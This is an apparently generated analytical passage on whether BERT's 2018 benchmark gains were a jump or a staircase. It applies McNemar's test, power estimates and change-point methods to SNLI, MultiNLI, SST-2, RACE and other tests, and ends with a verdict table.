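Card and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for comparing two systems on the same examples. It ignores the examples that both systems get right or both get wrong. If n₁ is the number that only the first system gets right, and n₂ the number that only the second does, the test computes

χ² = (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if the systems were equally good.

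CoVe's lead over ESIM on SNLI is almost certainly not statistically significant. It would be significant only if one network was right and the other wrong on no more than 26 of the 9,824 pairs, and two separately designed networks almost certainly differ on far more. BERT-large beat the sparse LSTM on SST-2 by 31 sentences. If the LSTM also made half of BERT's mistakes, BERT alone was right on about 78 sentences and the LSTM alone on 47. This gives a χ² of 7.7, so the gain is probably real.

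Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Card and colleagues estimated it by simulation. They assumed a true difference in accuracy and a rate of agreement between two systems, generated thousands of artificial test results, and counted how often McNemar's test found the difference. They estimated that the smallest improvement over the best systems of May 2020 that an experiment would detect 80% of the time was 1.02 points on SST-2, 0.67 on MultiNLI's matched set, 1.62 on MRPC and 5.26 on WNLI.

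These thresholds on SST-2 were probably higher in 2018, because less accurate systems disagree more often. With the overlap assumed above, the threshold is about 1.7 points, the same as BERT-large's gain, so an experiment on SST-2 would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of missing a real gain that large.

The MultiNLI threshold should also be about right for SNLI, which has almost the same number of test pairs and had similar accuracy in 2018. On SNLI, GPT's gain of 1.2 points and BERT's of 0.9 are above the threshold, while ELMo's 0.6 and CoVe's 0.1 are below it. On MultiNLI, the gains from GPT and BERT-large are each at least four times the threshold.

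Small tests also exaggerate the gains they detect, since a small true difference reaches significance only when luck adds to it. Luck also inflates record scores. If five equally good systems were each scored on a separate SST-2 test with a standard error of 0.67 points, the best would score about 0.8 points above its true accuracy on average. In practice the effect is smaller, because the systems are scored on the same test and their chance errors overlap. Card and colleagues estimated that only about half of the improvements they collected from GLUE papers would have been statistically significant, and most of the papers did not report significance tests.

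Weak baselines also inflate later gains. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem slightly by training each of their untuned baselines three times and using the run with the best development score.

### What newer tests for a change in trend would add

Researchers now use statistical methods to look for sudden changes in AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assume that model m scores

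score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

on benchmark b. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the sigmoid, which keeps scores between 0 and 100%. Because the curve flattens near the top, a small gain there counts for more than the same gain in the middle.

The same curve gives a rough check on SNLI and MultiNLI. Its inverse turns a score p into ln(p / (1 − p)), which should rise in proportion to capability on any one test. On this scale, GPT gains 0.18 over SAN on MultiNLI, and BERT-large gains 0.35 over GPT. On SNLI, the corresponding gains are 0.13 and 0.10, so BERT's step there isn't a jump even after this correction for the ceiling. The correction is incomplete because it assumes a limit of 100%, and Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark can hold scores below that.

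One method for finding accelerations fits a trend that can change slope once. On real data, it detected that progress became 1.95 times as fast around April 2024. But on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, so an acceleration detected in 2018 would need other evidence. The method could also miss a single large step followed by progress at the old rate, because it looks for a change of slope.

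The scan in *TasteVal* (2026), a study of AI systems' research judgement, suits that case better. It fits one line to the scores before a candidate date and another to those after it, so both the level and the slope can change. It tries every date with at least three models on each side and keeps the one where two lines improve the fit most. It then repeats the search on 3,000 artificial series without a break, to check how often it finds one by chance. In the *TasteVal* data, the trend broke in December 2025, and so strong a result would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

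This scan could not place a break at BERT in the MultiNLI scores from ESIM to RoBERTa, because only BERT-large and RoBERTa would fall after it. The latest date it could test is GPT's. Testing for a break at BERT would require scores from more 2019 systems and dates for every earlier system.

Another method, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), adds up each value's deviation from the average and looks for the point where the running total is furthest from zero. The researchers test significance by shuffling the order of the models, but warn that this confuses a steady trend with a sudden change. A straight rising line starts below its average and ends above it, so the running total moves far from zero even though the slope never changes. Scores on SST-2 would probably produce a "significant" change point for that reason alone.

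*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) gives a statistical version of the stacked-sigmoid idea. It fits separate S-curves for basic and reasoning abilities, and its forecast levels off unless another breakthrough arrives. The natural equivalent for 2018 would be one curve for frozen word vectors and another for fine-tuned language models. But the researchers judge the fit on the same few models they used to make it, and most tests have even fewer results from 2013 to 2018.

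### Verdicts by test and measure

In the final table, a step counts as a jump if it is at least twice as large as any other step in the record up to October 2018. This threshold is arbitrary, but readers can use the stated ratios to apply a different one. The last column gives BERT-large's lead over the trend in the full dated record.

| Test | Points: largest step against the next | Errors removed: largest step against the next | Years ahead, BERT-large |
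|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, four steps | BERT-large, 1.3 times: staircase | BERT-large, 1.7 times: staircase | history too short |
| SST-2 | Kim's network, 1.3 times: staircase | BERT-large, 1.2 times: staircase | 0–0.3: staircase |
| SNLI | attention, 2.3 times: jump in 2015 | attention, 1.7 times: staircase | 0–0.5: staircase |
| MultiNLI | BERT-large, 1.2 times: staircase | BERT-large, 1.8 times: staircase | 0–0.8: staircase |
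| SQuAD 1.1 | BiDAF, 4.4 times: jump in 2016 | BiDAF, 1.3 times: staircase | about 0.2: staircase |
| RACE | BERT-large, 1.8 times: staircase | BERT-large, 2.5 times: jump | 0.7: staircase |
| SWAG | GPT, 2.3 times: jump in 2018 | GPT, 1.2 times: staircase | history too short |

Only RACE shows a jump at BERT, and only when gains are measured as the share of errors removed. BERT-base removed 15% of GPT's errors on RACE and BERT-large removed 20% of BERT-base's, so counting the two models separately turns the jump into two moderate steps. GLUE could also show a jump if all of Wang and colleagues' baselines were added but BERT-base was left out, because BERT-large's gain would then be 2.8 times the next largest.
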